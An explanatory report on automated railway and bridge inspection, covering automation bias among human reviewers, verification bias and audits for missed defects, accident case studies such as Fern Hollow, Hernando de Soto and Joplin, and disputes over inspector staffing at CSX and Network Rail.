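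If all 20 of CSX's unconfirmed findings were false alarms, the instruments raised about one false alarm per 1,300 miles, which led to 20 wasted visits. If they were all defects that appear only under load, an inspector on foot could not see a third of the geometry defects, and closing those findings would leave dangerous track in use. Until the railroad knows which explanation is correct, an inspector's failure to find a defect should not be enough to lift a speed restriction.

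### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software auditing, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not report. Desk reviewers mainly risk errors of commission, such as accepting a false alarm or a label that is too mild.

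Most of the experiments come from outside infrastructure. The closest railway work is a hazard analysis, *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections* (France, Melnik and colleagues, 2021). The researchers interviewed staff at three passenger railroads and traced how each action in an inspection could lead to an accident, with and without geometry systems. One of their main themes was the pressure that production targets and scarce resources put on inspection and maintenance. The analysis helps identify where errors could arise, but it does not measure how often reviewers accept wrong findings.

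*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured errors of commission in a military identification task. Members of the public and cadets at the United States Military Academy first gave their own answer, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 per cent of cases (143 times) and the cadets in 3.9 per cent (20 times). The cadets were more resistant to wrong advice but not similarly more willing to accept correct advice. An inspector with the same habits would reject more false alarms but would be no better at accepting real ones.

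The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct the system's mistakes if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI more favourably.

Such figures may overstate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their work, and similar studies that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it. Track inspectors know their subject and have good reason to care about the result, so they may well do better than the members of the public in the military experiment. They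 also face time pressure, which an experiment may not reproduce.

Even experts can miss a machine's errors. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) cites a medical experiment in which experts looked for dividing cells in tissue images using AI labels. They failed to reject a significant number of false labels that the researchers had planted.

Review is also difficult because people tend to miss rare things, and the rare item in a queue may be either a defect or a false alarm. If 97 per cent of clamp alerts are real, an examiner gets used to accepting them and may accept a picture of debris, causing a wasted visit. An examiner used to seeing 97 per cent false alerts may instead dismiss a broken clamp. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop relying on automation at all. Cutting false alarms therefore makes the remaining alerts safer to review, as long as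 the filter does not discard real defects.

### Remedies

The lightest remedy for automation bias is to warn reviewers about it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on these systems. But a reviewer who knows about the bias and has 20 seconds for each picture is still likely to make mistakes.

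*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on a machine when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. This is only a partial remedy, since everyone in the military experiment decided first and some still switched to the wrong answer. That experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show how much deciding first helped. If a review queue contains only pictures that the software has flagged, the reviewer knows the machine's answer before opening one, so hiding the label works better when the queue also contains some unflagged pictures. Reviewing this way takes extra time, which is easier to justify for a doubtful crack than for a gauge reading that anyone can compare with a limit.

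Explanations are a less reliable aid. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An outline around a crack in a sharp photograph probably makes checking that easy, while a paragraph justifying a risk score probably doesn't.

A railroad can measure how carefully reviewers check by planting known cases in their queue, as the pathology experiment did. It could mix in old false alarms, real defects and defects labeled too mildly, then count how many the reviewer handles correctly. The 29-out-of-29 standard for detection trials works here too, and takes about six weeks at one planted case per working day. The software has to withdraw each planted case before it reaches a dispatcher, and the cases must look like ordinary work, or reviewers will learn to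 spot them. The Los Alamos tool has a related use, comparing trainees' decisions with cases that experts have already reviewed.

*Limiting the workload.* Before Network Rail added its new model, clamps alone produced over 350 alerts a day. Limiting the number of findings per reviewer per shift protects the quality of each review, but only if the railroad decides in advance what happens to the rest. Under Condition 8, the 24-hour deadline does not start until someone has reviewed the exception, so a backlog would delay protection without breaking the rule. It would be safer to slow trains automatically at any severe finding still unreviewed after a set number of hours. This would also give the railroad a financial reason to employ enough reviewers.

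Inspectors also need the authority to raise or lower the priority the machine assigns. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) argues that automated surveys shift decisions about priority from the inspector at the track to managers working from computer reports. For geometry defects, the waiver limits managers' choice by requiring them to protect every confirmed defect by a deadline. They have much more freedom over the order of repairs and over readings just inside the limits. The union has a point about those decisions, because the inspector at the site may know that the ground floods or that a poor joint lies a few yards away.

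Wrongly lowering a priority is riskier than wrongly raising one, because it may leave a defect under traffic rather than waste some of a crew's time. Experts can also be too sceptical of the machine. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* cites a study in which psychologists who rated their own expertise highly were more doubtful of AI suggestions that differed from their professional opinions. One qualified person should therefore be able to raise a priority or slow trains immediately, while lowering a priority should require a written reason and a second person's agreement. Given the labelling experiment's findings about effort, raising a priority should also take no more steps on the screen than accepting the machine's label.

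### Fern Hollow Bridge

None of these checks helps if the owner does not carry out the repair. On 28 January 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park with a bus and four cars on it. Nobody died, but two people were seriously injured. Inspectors, not software, had set the repair priorities, and they had reported the damage for more than 15 years.

The bridge's steel legs rusted through because blocked drains let water run down them. The NTSB's *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024) traces the damage through the inspection reports. In 2005 one leg had holes of up to 2 by 4 inches, and by 2015 there were holes a foot square. Every report from 2007 onwards recommended repairs to the legs, except the 2014 report, which made no maintenance recommendations.

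Pennsylvania gives each recommendation a priority code with a time limit. The code largely decided what the city did.

| Code | Time allowed | Examples at Fern Hollow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, critical | 7 days | Weight-limit signs, a corroded light pole, a severed cross-brace | The city acted |
| 1, high priority | 6 months | Damaged and misaligned signs | Two extra inspections in 2018; corrected by 2019 |
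| 2, priority | 24 months, the routine inspection interval | Holes and rusted-through stiffeners in the legs | Never repaired |
| 5, routine | Next work cycle | Clearing debris from the structure | No regular cleaning schedule |

The time limit for code 2 was the same as the interval between routine inspections. When the city missed that limit, the next report repeated the recommendation with the same code. Inspectors returned within six months if work on the signs was overdue, but not if work on the legs was overdue.

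The code was also probably wrong, because contractors had left the legs off the list of parts whose failure could bring down the bridge. The NTSB concluded that listing the legs would likely have given the repairs code 0 and prompted action within seven days. Since 2009, state guidance had given corrosion holes in such parts as an example of a critical finding. A machine-generated priority can be wrong in the same way if the software has the correct measurement but the wrong information about what the part does.

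Even with a better code, the state could not have ordered the city, which owned the bridge, to make repairs. It could only close the bridge or lower the weight limit. The state did have grounds to close the bridge, because a 2014 engineering calculation had overestimated its strength. According to the NTSB, a correct calculation would have required closure.

An owner can avoid this pattern by giving missed deadlines a consequence. When a repair is overdue, its priority should rise automatically, and a named engineer should have to either restrict the asset or sign a written reason for leaving it open. Repeating the recommendation should not reset the deadline. The NTSB also asked Pennsylvania to publish yearly figures on bridge repair recommendations so that people could track whether owners complete them. An owner that uses a machine-ranked list could publish the same figures, along with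 the age of the oldest unrepaired finding in each priority band.

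## Looking for defects the machine did not flag

Inspectors had at least put the legs of the Fern Hollow Bridge on a list. A defect the machine does not flag gets no priority code or deadline, and an owner that sends crews only to flagged places may not learn of it until something breaks.

In the earlier example of 10,000 track segments, the machine flagged 244, of which 45 needed urgent repair. Of the 9,756 it did not flag, 5 also needed urgent repair. If crews inspect only the flagged segments, they will record 45 urgent defects, all found by the machine. Sensitivity calculated from those records is 100 per cent, although the true figure is 90 per cent. A machine that had found only 10 of the 50 would also score 100 per cent.

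### How inspection records hide misses

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have biopsies, which find cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have biopsies, which find cancer in 5. Among people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent.

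The usual correction, which Cronin and Vickers attribute to Begg and Greenes, applies the cancer rate found among the people checked in each group to the whole group. Two-thirds of the people with abnormal scans is about 67 cancers, and one-eighth of those with normal scans is another 50, so the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 per cent. A railroad can make the same correction only if crews visit some unflagged segments that are typical of the rest. If inspectors chose those segments because something looked wrong, the correction will overstate how many defects the machine missed.

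The corrected figure is also unstable when the check finds few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77 per cent. With one cancer it would be 87 per cent, and with none it would be 100 per cent. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent, which would have fallen to 70 per cent if the check had found one missed case.

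Machine learning has a related problem called *selective labels*, where a label is the recorded answer that a model learns from. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use the example of bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that person, and the judge may have relied on something that nobody wrote down. Similarly, infrastructure owners only learn the condition of the places that somebody chose to visit.

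This makes it hard to judge new software on old records. If a new model flags 60 segments that the old one passed, the records contain no visits to them, so anywhere from none to all of them could be defective. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem at a lender, which had repayment data only for the loans its officers had approved. A railroad can get the missing data more easily than the lender, because it can send someone to look at the 60 segments.

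Lakkaraju and colleagues make use of differences among human decision-makers. On a railroad, some supervisors may send crews to many more low-ranked segments than others. The records of the supervisors who send more crews would give some idea of what the others are missing, as long as the territories are similar.

### Retraining on the machine's own choices

If the owner records every unvisited segment as sound, the 5 missed defects enter the training data as examples of good track, and the next model learns to pass similar defects.

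*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such a loop in software that divides police visits between two areas. The model is an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each area. Each day the software draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The paper proves that when visits find crime 10 per cent of the time in one area and 11 per cent in the other, the second area's share of visits tends towards 100 per cent. Crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where the officer went, weaken the effect but do not eliminate it.

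Track surveys should be less prone to this. Sensors measure flagged and unflagged segments alike, a fixed gauge limit does not change with the records, and a repaired defect no longer prompts visits. The urn better describes a risk model that learns only from inspectors' findings, such as one that chooses which culverts to visit each year. In either case, the owner should record unvisited assets as "unknown" and collect some labels from places the model did not choose.

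Flint, Michigan, had to do this when it searched for the lead pipes that had contaminated its drinking water. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues report in *ActiveRemediation* (2018) that 165 of the first 171 excavations in the main programme found lead in the public part of the pipe. But officials had picked homes where they expected lead, mostly in three neighbourhoods, so the 96 per cent rate was weak evidence about the rest of the city. Digging up a pipe cost at least $2,500. The researchers and the city's contractors settled on using a truck that loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it out, for as little as $250 a hole. The researchers used it partly to inspect a representative sample of homes.

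Even that sample had a gap, because the truck could not dig through paving, and 20 to 25 per cent of attempts failed. If homes with paved frontages tend to have different pipes, estimates from the sample would be wrong for those homes. A track audit has the same problem if crews skip selected segments that are hard to reach and inspect easier ones instead.

### What clean random visits prove

Visiting unflagged segments at random is the most direct way to measure what the machine misses. The arithmetic is the same as in the 29-out-of-29 calculation for detection trials. If *n* random visits find no segment needing urgent repair, the owner can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3/*n* of the unflagged segments need it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons whose patients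 had not yet had a particular complication.

The table applies it to the 9,756 unflagged segments. The last column combines the possible misses with the 45 urgent segments the machine found.

| Clean random visits | Upper limit on the rate | Urgent segments that could remain | Lowest sensitivity still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 293 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% | 98 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 61% |
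| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5 | 90% |

At 100 visits a month, 6,000 visits would take the crews five years. The rule slightly overstates the work because it ignores that each visit shortens a finite list of unvisited segments. With that correction, about 4,400 clean visits would rule out five or more urgent segments. That is still 45 per cent of the unflagged track, and since five such segments do exist, the crews would probably find at least one of them.

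Smaller audits can easily mislead. If 5 of 9,756 segments are urgent, there is an 86 per cent chance that inspectors making 300 visits will find none of them. If they find one, scaling up that result gives an estimate of 33 missed segments, more than six times the true number.

Random audits therefore cannot show that a machine rarely misses urgent defects, but they are better at detecting large failures. If a bad software update had left 98 urgent segments unflagged, 300 visits would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

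American drinking-water rules include an audit of this kind. The Environmental Protection Agency requires water utilities to check a random selection of the pipes they have classed as non-lead, leaving out those with the best evidence (EPA, 2024). An inspector has to see each selected pipe at two points. A utility with 9,756 pipes to choose from would check 371, and if it found no errors, the rule of three would still allow about 79 misclassified pipes. If the audit finds an error, the utility should work out whether it is isolated or comes from the method used to classify the pipe. If the method is at fault, the utility may have to move other pipes to "unknown". A railroad that finds a missed defect could do the same with every segment that has the same type of fastening or was surveyed by the same sensor.

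### Other ways to find the five missed segments

An owner can improve on random visits by inspecting more often where misses are more likely, such as segments that scored just below the alarm threshold, newly installed types of track, and places surveyed in snow. Abernethy and colleagues proposed a method for Flint that gives uncertain homes a higher chance of inspection without reducing any other home's chance to zero. To estimate the total number of missed defects, the owner must record each segment's chance of inspection. A defect found in a group where crews visited half the segments counts as two, and one found where they visited one in a hundred counts as a hundred.

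The next table compares the options under four assumptions: a crew on an audit visit finds any urgent defect present; 3 of the 5 missed segments are among 500 doubtful ones; a routine visual inspection finds 65 per cent of defects (the average in the Purdue bridge trial); and a second type of instrument finds 80 per cent.

| Method | Segments covered | Missed segments found, on average |
|---|---|---|
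| Random visits | 300 | 0.15 |
| Visits to doubtful segments | 300 | 1.8 |
| One routine visual inspection | 9,756 | 3.25 |
| One survey with a second instrument | 9,756 | 4 |

If the second instrument raises false alarms on 2 per cent of sound segments, it adds about 195 wasted visits. Targeted visits depend on the owner's guess about where the machine performs poorly, and they will not find a defect in a segment that the machine rated sound with confidence.

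Routine visual inspection is probably the best general protection against misses on railways. It looks expensive in the table, but an inspector in a vehicle can cover many segments in a day. If it is done less often, a missed defect can stay in the track longer. Inspectors should record what they find before seeing the machine's list, so that their inspection is an independent check. For gauge that widens only under a train, the second check has to be another measurement under load.

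### Estimating the total from two methods

Two independent methods can also provide an estimate of how many defects both have missed. Ecologists count animals this way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The formula is

estimated total = (found by machine × found by inspectors) ÷ found by both

Suppose the machine finds 45 urgent defects, inspectors working separately find 30, and 27 are on both lists. The machine found 27 of the inspectors' 30, which suggests a sensitivity of 90 per cent. The estimated total is 45 × 30 ÷ 27, or 50. Together the two methods found 48 different defects, so about 2 remain undetected.

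The estimate is too low when both methods miss the same hard cases. If the track also contained 10 defects that neither could detect, the counts would not change, and the formula would still give 50 instead of 60. Missed matches raise the estimate. If poor positioning meant that only 20 of the 27 shared defects were matched, it would rise to about 68.

A British derailment shows that human and automated inspections can miss the same defect in practice. RAIB, the country's rail accident investigator, found in *Derailment of a freight train at Audenshaw* (2025) that neither kind of inspection could reliably detect the failure of the screws holding the track on a bridge. The track geometry had stayed within limits, so the measurements required no action. *Freight derailment at Audenshaw*, from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, mentions at least three earlier screw failures at the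 bridge that the local team had not reported. A record of those failures might have revealed the problem, which an overlap estimate would have missed.

The formula also fails when the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. In CSX's April figures, for example, the machines reported only geometry defects and the inspectors reported none of that type. An estimate makes sense only for a type of defect that both methods can find.

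### Track that nobody measured

A segment can also be unflagged because the survey never reached it or the sensor was not working. If a dirty lens had spoiled the data for 400 of the 9,756 segments, the software could not have flagged defects in them, however good it was. At the network's average rate, about two of those 400 segments would need urgent repair.

Several British derailments happened on track with such gaps. At Sheffield, screws had failed weeks or months before a derailment. RAIL (2021) reported that the one vehicle equipped to measure the track there was supposed to come every three months but had made no recording runs since November 2019, because it was out of service for an overhaul. Visual inspections also missed the broken screws. RAIB (2017) described a similar failure at East Somerset Junction, where the rails spread on a curve that had not received its mandatory geometry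 measurements.

The problem persists. According to *Derailment at Hopetown Junction, Darlington, 31 January 2026*, Network Rail's measurement trains did not cover the line, so nobody had measured its gauge under load. A supervisor had recorded no new faults there six weeks before the derailment.

American rules for finding flaws inside rails deal with this better. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a test does not count if the equipment operator decides that the rail's surface condition prevented a valid search. The railroad must then test again, limit trains to 25 miles an hour or take the rail out of use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a valid search also requires equipment that works as intended and a qualified operator to interpret the results. Railroads must record untested stretches, a duty already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002).

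Owners of other survey systems could apply the same principle by giving each segment one of three results: defect reported, no defect reported, or no valid survey. A segment without a valid survey should keep its old inspection schedule. Owners can catch a sensor that produces plausible but wrong readings by regularly running it over a spot with known measurements and investigating any survey with unusually few reported defects.

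### The Hernando de Soto Bridge

On 11 May 2021, inspectors checking the cables of the Hernando de Soto Bridge, which carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis, saw that a steel girder had partly broken. The girder was one of the ties that hold the ends of the bridge's arches together, and its complete failure could have brought down the span. The authorities closed the bridge for almost three months.

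*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) reports that the crack was already visible in drone video from May 2019, and it also seems to appear in a photograph a kayaker took in 2016. The drone footage came from an inspection of the cables and upper part of the bridge, according to the Arkansas Department of Transportation's *ARDOT Confirms Failure in Inspection Process and Vows to Increase Redundancies* (2021). The camera recorded the crack, but nobody was examining that girder. A survey log should therefore state which parts people examined and which defects they looked for, as well as what the camera filmed.

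The department's own inspectors missed the crack every year from 2016 to 2020, but the five inspections were far from independent. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* reports that the same person inspected that part of the bridge in four of the five years, and that managers had not acted adequately on colleagues' concerns about his work. The department dismissed the inspector, who said that safety concerns about the inspection equipment had kept him from spotting the crack, according to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*. Either explanation would apply every year, so repeating the inspection added little protection. If the inspections had been independent, each with a 65 per cent chance of finding the crack, all five would have missed it only about once in 190 times.

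An earlier miss had lasted much longer. In 1982 an ultrasonic test of the same weld recorded a one-inch flaw but missed two cracks, 6¾ and 8 inches long, which Santosuosso and colleagues think had formed before the bridge opened. A Tennessee official suggested that the testers had covered too small an area, because a factory repair had made the weld unusually wide. In 2011 the Federal Highway Administration advised states to test such welds unless they had already done so, according to UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022). The 1982 test counted, so the bridge was exempt from a new ultrasonic test, the check most likely to have found the missed cracks.

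Owners can trace any failure back through earlier surveys in this way to find out whether a valid survey covered the spot, whether the data showed the defect, whether the software flagged it, and whether a reviewer rejected it. The remedy depends on the answers, and ranges from rescheduling a survey to retraining the model. Tracing failures takes little effort because every case is a known miss, but it comes late if the owner waits for accidents. Broken rails, faults reported by train drivers and defects that inspectors find by chance provide more cases than accidents do, and cause less harm.

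The owner should then search for the same defect elsewhere. Crews tested about 500 other welds on the Hernando de Soto Bridge during the closure and found no other major defects. In December 2021 the Federal Highway Administration told states to run ultrasonic tests on bridges with similar weaknesses.

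## Keeping inspectors skilled, sufficient in number and safe

Desk reviews, site visits and searches of unflagged track all depend on inspectors who can recognise defects. Most learned to do this on routine patrols, which automated surveys reduce. An owner that cuts patrols therefore needs other ways to train inspectors and keep them in practice. It also needs enough inspectors for the work that remains.

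### From patrols to site visits

Under the American waiver, a railroad can drop one of its two weekly visual inspections. Inspectors then do more visits to places the machine has flagged, read more charts and spend more time working out why defects keep coming back. A geometry system can detect that the track has sunk again at the same spot, but someone still has to find out whether the cause is a blocked drain, rotten ties or soft ground.

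Inspectors need the survey data to do this. An unnamed CSX inspector complained that many colleagues had only just gained access to data that had existed for years, and that others still had no access. The World Socialist Web Site, which is openly hostile to the railroads, reported the complaint in *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver*.

The table gives the main American legal requirements for four roles. The last column is a suggestion and goes beyond the law.

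| Role | Main legal requirements | Extra training for work with automated surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Track inspector | A year's experience of track inspection, or a mix of experience and coursework; proof to the railroad of the ability to detect defects and prescribe remedies; written authority | Reading charts, allowing for movement under load, tracing causes |
| Reviewer of geometry data | Training and qualification by the railroad, under the waiver | Recognising sensor faults; regular days on the track |
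| Operator of ultrasonic rail-testing equipment | A documented course and 160 hours of supervised experience | Practice on rare types of flaw |
| Leader of a bridge inspection team | An approved course, relevant experience, and 18 hours of refresher training every five years | Knowing what drone pictures cannot show |

The data reviewer's job is the newest and has the vaguest requirements. Britain has gaps too, and Network Rail plans to fill "missing routes to competence for engineering" in the same programme that expands automated inspection.

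Training courses can't replace familiarity with a stretch of track. An inspector who rides it twice a week notices that a curve has become rougher since last month, while someone sent to one reported spot can compare it only with old survey data. But one person can miss the same defect year after year, as happened at the Hernando de Soto Bridge. A sensible compromise is to give each territory a regular inspector and occasionally send a different one.

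### Evidence of lost skill

Nobody appears to have measured whether track inspectors lose skill after automation. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. Doctors used the software for some patients but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before it was introduced with those in the three months after.

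Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result is worrying because these doctors were experienced, but the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline continues or reverses.

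The result is most relevant to an inspector who searches pictures while software marks suspect fasteners, because the doctors did much the same thing. It is less relevant to geometry surveys, because an inspector who leaves geometry to the machine gives up practice at something that was never a large part of the job. According to BMWED, only 156 of the 7,142 inspector-found defects in BNSF's waiver submission, about 2 per cent, concerned geometry.

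Disuse is a bigger concern under the waiver than in the Polish study, where doctors still examined every patient themselves. An inspector who rides a line once a week instead of twice gets half the practice at noticing loose bolts and bad ties, and the study did not test the effect of less practice.

A railroad could test this by sending inspectors over a course with known defects before it cuts patrols, and over a second course a year later. Suppose they find 65 per cent of the defects the first time, the average in the Purdue bridge trial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 6 percentage points, the railroad would need roughly 1,000 results from each round, which it could get by having 15 inspectors each look for 70 defects. It should also test some inspectors whose patrols have not changed, in case the second course is harder than the first.

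### The inspector's workload at Joplin

Skilled inspectors also need time. On 25 September 2021, an Amtrak train derailed on a curve near Joplin, Montana, killing three passengers and injuring 49 people. The NTSB blamed a combination of worn rail, joints that sank under passing trains and a misalignment of the track. It could not confirm that any of these conditions alone breached a limit.

The regular inspector had been worried about the curve. The ride over it had been rougher since July, when crews bolted in a short replacement rail. Two days before the accident, the inspector pointed out the joints to a manager who was riding along, but they did not stop to look. The inspector had not walked the curve since autumn 2020, and the NTSB concluded that the most likely reason was lack of time.

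In September, the inspector had worked about 224 hours over 17 days, or just over 13 hours a day. On the last inspection before the derailment, the inspector was assigned 126.8 miles of track in a 13½-hour shift, which required an average of more than 9 miles an hour, including stops. Nobody had applied for the vacant inspector posts.

These hours were legal because the federal 12-hour limit for train crews, signal workers and dispatchers does not cover track inspectors. When the NTSB asked for limits for track workers, the Federal Railroad Administration replied that it had no authority to set them. A 2022 rule requires large railroads to have fatigue plans that cover inspectors. BNSF told the NTSB that it monitored hours "very closely", which troubled the investigators because it suggested that the railroad considered such hours acceptable.

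The machines did not find the problem either. Five geometry surveys between 17 July and 1 September reported no defects on the curve, and a locomotive with sensors for rough ride passed on 20 September and reported nothing. On the day of the accident, the misalignment grew from less than an inch at 1:30 p.m. to about 2.9 inches at 1:42, though the video estimate could be off by an inch. The train derailed a little over two hours later. Weekly or twice-weekly inspections could not be relied on to catch such a fast change, so the NTSB recommended ride monitors on all trains of the large freight and intercity railroads. It also thought that a recent inspection on foot would probably have revealed the failing joints, and that monitors should supplement inspectors rather than replace them.

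The Joplin derailment, which opponents of the waiver cite, happened under the schedule they want to keep. The inspector had ridden over the curve twice that week, as the rules required. Those rides left little time for walking inspections.

The waiver could therefore make things better or worse. Suppose an inspector has 120 miles of track and covers 9 miles an hour. Inspecting it twice a week takes about 27 hours, and inspecting it once takes about 13. The railroad can have the inspector spend the hours saved walking curves and joints. Or it can add another 120 miles to the territory, which leaves the inspector as busy as before and still without time to walk the track. The waiver regulates how often inspections take place. To find out which option the railroad chose, a regulator would also have to ask for miles per inspector and hours spent on foot.

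### The staffing dispute at CSX

CSX began using the waiver on 1 July 2026, and by September the union BMWED was accusing it of cutting too far. The union's main claims were that human inspections had fallen by 40 per cent in 90 days, that CSX planned to cut its track maintenance workforce by 29 per cent, and that workers who found defects were under pressure not to report them (summary of an interview with two BMWED officials, America's Work Force Union Podcast, *BMWED on CSX Cutting Track Workers While Reporting Record Profits*).

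In reply, CSX described the job cuts as an adjustment to seasonal work and maintenance needs, and told the magazine *Trains* that "required inspections, maintenance and infrastructure renewal work will continue" (Fields, 2026, *CSX union warns of major maintenance workforce cuts*). This does not contradict the 40 per cent figure, because the waiver lowers the number of inspections required. The reply does not address the claim about pressure.

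CSX's own numbers make the 40 per cent figure plausible for the lines under the waiver. In April, inspectors probably covered those lines nearly three times a week. Dropping one weekly inspection would be a 34 per cent cut, and dropping to the minimum of one a week would be a 66 per cent cut. But those lines are only about 3,000 of CSX's roughly 20,000 route miles. If the union means the whole railroad, the waiver can explain only part of the drop. The monthly reports that CSX must file should show whether the figure is right for the waiver lines.

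CSX was reducing staff well before July. Trains' *CSX lays off 166 managerial workers, furloughs conductors* reports a round of cuts in January that the chief executive attributed to "challenging economic conditions". A union letter, TCU's *Happy Labor Executives and Major Shareholders Day Weekend* (2026), cites CSX's accounts as its source for the fall in headcount. The table combines these with the September plans that Fields describes.

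| Change | Timing | Connection to the waiver |
|---|---|---|
| 166 managers laid off, 193 conductors furloughed | January 2026 | None apparent |
| Average rail workforce down from 21,300 to 20,063 | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | None direct, as CSX had not started using it |
| Fewer visual inspections on 40 subdivisions | From 1 July 2026 | Direct |
| About 900 workers in travelling gangs furloughed | Autumn 2026 to late February 2027 | None direct, as these gangs renew track |
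| 165 maintenance posts abolished | Announced September 2026 | Possible, as the cuts include some people who inspect track |

If the union's 29 per cent refers to the maximum of 1,062 furloughs, CSX has about 3,660 track maintenance workers. The 165 permanent cuts would then be between 4 and 5 per cent of them, so most of the 29 per cent should return in the spring, although a union official told Fields that some furloughs could become permanent.

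Winter layoffs predate the 2025 waiver. In 2023, Union Pacific warned of up to 1,350 furloughs, then said that so many were highly unlikely, according to Trains' *Planned Union Pacific maintenance-of-way furloughs spark controversy*. Its gangs were due back in early January. CSX's break is longer. A worker quoted in World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX announces hundreds of track maintenance worker layoffs* (2026) said that the rail gangs would stop at the end of September and most others in October or November. In previous years, the worker said, they had mostly worked into December.

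The cuts and the waiver could still worsen each other's effects. If gangs replace fewer ties and less rail, inspectors will have more defects to find, and local crews will have more to repair. For example, BMWED said CSX planned to cut the workforce at one location from 12 to four, who would look after 142 miles of main line and several yards.

The claim that CSX inspectors are pressured not to report defects is the most serious and the hardest to check from outside. The waiver gives CSX little reason to suppress their findings because, as BMWED notes, the defect rates it must report for the waiver count only what automated surveys find. A shortage of crews is a more likely motive, since every reported defect needs a repair or a speed limit. The claim remains an untested allegation, but federal inspectors could test it by examining track shortly after CSX's inspectors do, comparing the findings,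 and interviewing CSX's inspectors in confidence.

### Modernising Maintenance in Britain

Network Rail reorganised its maintenance teams under its Modernising Maintenance programme. The RMT, a rail union, condemned the results in a review based on the experiences of more than 6,000 members. Morning Star's *RMT report reveals cost of Network Rail's ‘catastrophic’ maintenance reforms* puts the saving at £100 million and claims that the programme halved the number of maintenance staff. The newspaper is sympathetic to the union, and a cut that large needs to be confirmed with Network Rail's staffing records. Because the union opposes the programme, its review is useful for finding problems but cannot show how common they are.

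The regulator, ORR, has treated the programme partly as a success, listing modernising maintenance among the efforts behind £325 million of efficiency improvements in 2024–25, 24 per cent above the target. That figure measures cost and is little evidence of whether the remaining teams can do all their inspections.

ORR's other findings suggest that inspectors and local repair crews will have more to do because, as at CSX, renewals are being postponed. ORR's *Annual Assessment of Network Rail 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2025* describes a plan to spend less on renewing assets and more on repairs that extend their lives. A year later, inflation had cut renewals in England and Wales to 83 per cent of the original plan, and ORR wanted more evidence of how Network Rail would protect the safety and condition of its ageing infrastructure.

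In *Chief Inspector's review*, ORR's chief railway inspector, Hines, found that Network Rail's safety performance was stable in 2025–26, but that regions differed in how well they planned workloads and managed assets. These differences are consistent with the union's complaint that some teams are overstretched, but Hines does not attribute them to Modernising Maintenance. To judge the programme, ORR would need each depot's figures for overdue inspections, unfilled posts and overtime from before and after the change.

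### The danger of working near trains

The strongest reason to send fewer people onto the track is that trains kill them. On 3 July 2019, six workers were maintaining a set of points (a switch) at Margam in South Wales when a passenger train hit them at about 50 miles an hour, killing Gareth Delbridge and Michael Lewis and narrowly missing a third worker. According to RAIB's *Report 11/2020* (2020), the driver had braked about nine seconds earlier and kept sounding the horn. ITV News' *Network Rail safety failings contributed to Margam rail worker deaths* (2020) reported that no official lookout was in place, and that RAIB had criticised Network Rail for failing over many years to protect track workers adequately from moving trains.

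The workers at Margam were not patrolling, so fewer patrols would not have kept them off the track. The accident is often relevant to arguments about patrols, but it shows how dangerous any work is on a line that is open to trains.

The Margam accident also shows that a written plan is not enough to keep workers safe. Kay points out in *Track workers struck by a train at Margam* that the workers had a safe work pack for that day. Hines reports that Network Rail has since reduced its riskier working practices, but describes a recent fatal incident at Radlett and warns that workers do not always get the protection planned for them.

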